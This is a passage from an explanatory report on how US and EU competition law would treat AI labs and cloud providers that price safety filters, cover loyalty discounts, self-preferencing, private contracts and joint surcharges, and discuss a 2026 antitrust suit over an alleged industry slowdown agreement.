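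The discount would probably pass the test easily. A developer pays 1.48 cents for the customer-support request from the earlier examples on Sol, or 1.33 cents after the discount. If Sol has the 73 percent gross margin that Zhang and colleagues estimated for a typical model, the request costs OpenAI about 0.4 cents to serve. A $500,000 credit is a harder case, because the startup pays nothing until the credit runs out. But a lab that later raised its prices to recover the money would lose developers to other labs, so the credit would pass under the second part of the test.

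EU law is stricter, but only for dominant companies. Since the *AKZO* ruling of 1991, courts have presumed that a dominant company breaks the law if it charges less than its average variable cost, roughly the cost of serving each extra request. A price above that but below average total cost is illegal if it is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. The complainant doesn't have to show that the company could recover its losses. Total cost includes training, so a lab could make money on every request and still charge less than its average total cost. Its internal emails would then matter a great deal as evidence of whether it planned to eliminate a rival. A memo explaining that filtered traffic costs less to investigate for abuse would help the lab.

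### When the discount depends on loyalty

A lab could give the discount only to developers who send it all their requests, to keep them from sending the riskier ones elsewhere. That would turn a discount for using a filter into a loyalty discount, which carries much more legal risk.

Suppose a developer spends $100,000 a month at list price and gets 10 percent off everything if it stays entirely with one lab. It can't easily move most of its work, because it has adapted its software to that lab's model. A rival competing for the rest could charge at most:

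rival's highest price = spending that can move − discount × total spending

A developer that moves work to a rival would lose its whole $10,000 discount. If $20,000 of the work can move, the rival could charge up to $10,000 for it and might still make a profit. If only $10,000 can move, the rival would have to do the work for free.

EU courts use this kind of calculation to judge whether a dominant company's discount could exclude a rival that is just as efficient. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion over its loyalty rebates but eventually lost the case, largely because of errors in its version of the test. The US appeals court that covers California uses similar arithmetic for discounts on bundles of different products. More generally, a US complainant challenging an exclusive deal must show that the deal closes off a substantial share of the market.

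Safety would be a weak reason for a lab to demand all of a developer's traffic. The lab can check its own filter even if the developer also uses another lab, so exclusivity adds little protection that a court would recognize.

### A cloud company that rates its rivals' models

Suppose a large cloud company rated all the models it sold, including its own, and charged less for those it rated safer. It might sincerely believe its ratings, but it would also profit from rating its own models well. Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, notes that the parent companies of the three largest clouds can supply, buy from, compete with and invest in the same firms. Amazon, for example, sells Anthropic's models, competes with them and owns part of Anthropic.

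A complainant in the EU would first have to prove that the cloud company was dominant. The three largest together have about two thirds of the world market, according to Ramzanali, but under the Commission's guidance a single company with less than 40 percent is unlikely to be dominant. Some national markets are more concentrated. *Competition in the Provision of Cloud Computing Services* (Koo and Hogg, 2025), a background paper for the OECD, reports that Amazon and Microsoft together have up to 80 percent of the market in some of the OECD's largest member economies.

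The complainant would then have to show that the cloud company treated comparable models differently in a way that could exclude competitors. In 2024 the EU's highest court upheld a €2.4 billion fine against Google for ranking its own shopping service above its rivals' in search results. The court added that even a dominant company can sometimes legally favor its own product. A cloud company could therefore defend itself by showing that its own model was safer and that the discount was no larger than necessary.

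That defense failed for Hilti, a maker of nail guns. Hilti gave smaller discounts to customers who bought its cartridges without its nails, and said that rival nails were dangerous. An EU court ruled in 1991 that it is not a dominant company's job to eliminate products it considers dangerous on its own initiative, because public authorities are responsible for that. Hilti had not complained to the British authorities about the nails. A cloud company that gave smaller discounts on rival models because it judged them less safe would be in a similar position. Because safety tests disagree, rivals could accuse it of choosing the test on which its own model scored best.

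Rivals have fewer options in the United States. Courts usually look for a market share well above half before they find a monopoly, and even a monopolist has no general duty to help its competitors. The main federal law against price discrimination, the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, covers goods but not services such as cloud computing. A lab that lost sales to a cloud company's own model would probably need evidence of below-cost prices or exclusive contracts.

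### How private prices hide favoritism

Large cloud customers rarely pay list price. A customer might negotiate a percentage discount and some credits by promising to spend $5 million over three years. Ramzanali describes how these private discounts and credits give each customer its own price. Koo and Hogg report concerns that credits and volume discounts could distort competition.

A cloud company could therefore publish a fair safety discount and undo it in private. In a hypothetical example, two similar customers each use $100,000 worth of AI a month at list price. One uses a rival lab's model, and the other uses the cloud company's own model, which has the same safety rating.

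| Step | Customer using the rival's model | Customer using the cloud company's model |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| After the 10 percent safety discount | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| After a private discount of 5 or 15 percent | $85,500 | $76,500 |
| After credits of $0 or $10,000 | $85,500 | $66,500 |

The cloud company's model ends up 22 percent cheaper, even though the published discount was the same. The rival lab can't see either contract. Even if it could, the cloud company might have an innocent explanation, such as a longer commitment from the second customer. To find a pattern, somebody would have to compare many contracts of similar size and length, and normally only a regulator or a court can demand to see them.

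Contracts also make it easier for the cloud company to discount its own model. Amazon may need Anthropic's consent to discount Claude but can change the price of an Amazon model whenever it likes. If the cloud company discounts only its own model, the reason could be that a rival lab refused to accept a lower price, rather than favoritism.

Outsiders may take years to challenge a private deal. In October 2025, ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft over what they called a secretive agreement from OpenAI's early days (*Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation*, 2025). They allege that the agreement inflated ChatGPT's prices from the time the service began. If they are right, customers overpaid for nearly three years before the subscribers sued.

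### Several labs charge more for unfiltered access

A lab that adds a surcharge on its own will lose some developers to labs that don't. The leading labs could address this by agreeing on a surcharge, say 20 percent extra for unfiltered access, but this is the legally riskiest of these designs because American courts treat price agreements between competitors as illegal in themselves.

A developer who sued would have to prove that the labs had agreed on the surcharge and that it had overpaid as a result. It would not have to show that the labs dominated the market or that the 20 percent rate was unreasonable. If the customer-support company ran its $5,920 of monthly Astra requests without a filter, the surcharge would cost it $1,184 a month, or $14,208 a year. American law triples damages, so the labs could owe this small customer $42,624 for each year. The government could also prosecute,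 and the penalties are fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for the people involved.

Competing providers would not avoid price-fixing law by agreeing to withhold credits instead of adding a surcharge. In the 1980 *Catalano* case, beer wholesalers agreed to stop giving shops short-term, interest-free credit. The Supreme Court treated this as price fixing because such credit is equivalent to a discount.

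Arguing that the surcharge made AI safer would not help the labs either. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because the law does not let competitors defend an agreement by saying that competition is harmful. The labs could reply that they were correcting a harm to outsiders, but the engineers made the same claim.

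EU law is slightly more permissive. Article 101 allows an agreement that improves products or technology, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. In 1999 the Commission used this exemption to let washing machine makers that together had over 90 percent of European sales agree to stop making their least efficient machines. That agreement did not cover prices. In 2011 the Commission fined Procter & Gamble and Unilever €315 million for fixing detergent prices under an arrangement that grew out of a joint environmental project.

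The two cases suggest a legally safer way for labs to cooperate. They could agree through an open standards body on what a filter must block, and each could then decide alone whether to charge for turning it off. They may legally watch and copy each other's published prices. But they should expect subpoenas if three labs all add a surcharge of exactly 20 percent the week after a standards meeting.

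### The subscribers' suit over an AI slowdown

A lawsuit filed on September 18, 2026, tests how far AI labs can cooperate on safety. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California, and they want to represent every paying subscriber in the country. The case is called *Buist v. Anthropic*, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

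The plaintiffs say Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow AI development, mostly on September 12. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that day calling for the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of the other three companies replied publicly in agreement. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press).

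The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding together to slow down. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. They would presumably accept a safety surcharge that one lab set on its own, but consider it illegal if four labs agreed to impose it.

None of the four companies immediately answered a request for comment, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). News and docket searches in December 2026 found no later reply, ruling or dismissal, so the case was apparently still at an early stage.

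The plaintiffs built their complaint from public statements, which may be its main weakness. A chief executive who praises a rival's essay hasn't necessarily promised to do anything. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the company's October stock market filing that Anthropic will not slow down by itself. Anthropic could use this to argue that it never committed to slowing down, but the plaintiffs could use it as evidence that the plan depended on everyone joining. The plaintiffs would also have to put a value on AI progress that never happened. A developer who paid a surcharge agreed between providers could value its loss much more easily, since the surcharge would appear on every bill.

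### The argument over a waiver

Amodei had foreseen the problem and, in his essay, asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. Three days after the essay, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that the three labs were already working together on safety problems.

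The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they also propose a way to structure safety talks.

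Supporters of clearer antitrust rules say labs may be avoiding useful work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an argument that antitrust worries may keep labs from testing unreleased models together, when the results could still affect a release. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support a bill to protect legitimate cooperation on security. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller thinks existing law already leaves labs more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

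In November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether labs that slow or coordinate releases for safety need special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought the engineers' case arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety against lost competition, and that accepting safety as an excuse would invite many other excuses. At least one was open to an exemption, and one preferred to regulate AI directly. The Chamber did not give exact counts or ask about prices.

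Even a broad competition-law waiver that lets AI labs discuss safety would probably not allow them to agree on a shared surcharge. Labs can compare how well their filters work without discussing what they charge, so a regulator would have little reason to extend the waiver to prices.

The FTC and the Justice Department have been slow to replace their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. They asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to create safe harbors for AI safety and cybersecurity. The agencies were still working on the guidelines in July, and a search in December found no new version. Until new guidelines are issued, labs can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends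 to challenge a specific plan. Several of the Chamber's experts recommended these letters. However, a letter does not bind private plaintiffs, so subscribers or developers could still sue.

### What would lower the risk

A single lab that discounts its own filtered model needs few precautions if it prices the model above cost and doesn't require developers to buy only from it, but a cloud company that rates other companies' models needs many more. The cloud company could start by publishing its criteria before it tests any models, so that rival labs know how to qualify. It could still choose criteria that favor its own model.

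An independent tester would be a better safeguard and the best answer to the Hilti ruling, because the cloud company would no longer be judging its competitors. The tester should choose the tests as well as run them. A government body such as CAISI would be more convincing than a consultancy that depends on the cloud company for work.

The cloud company could also apply the same discount to every qualifying model and list it separately on the bill. The earlier example showed that equal public terms prove little if private terms differ, so an outside auditor should compare what similar customers actually pay. Ramzanali would go further and have Congress require cloud companies to be neutral and separate some of their businesses. That would remove much of the motive for favoritism, but it is a very large reform to make just for a safety discount.

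None of these measures would make it legal for labs to fix a surcharge together. The government could instead set the surcharge itself, as a tax on unfiltered access, so the labs would not need to agree on one. An American state can also shield private companies from federal antitrust law, but it has to adopt a clear policy and actively supervise the prices. Approving the labs' agreement would not be enough.

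Government discounts raise a different problem in the EU, which restricts subsidies that favor particular companies. A member state can generally give a company up to €300,000 over three years without the Commission's approval. A voucher for 10 percent of the customer-support company's Astra bill would come to about $21,000 over that period, well within the limit. A voucher for half the bill of a company that spent €1 million a year on AI would exceed the limit within eight months.
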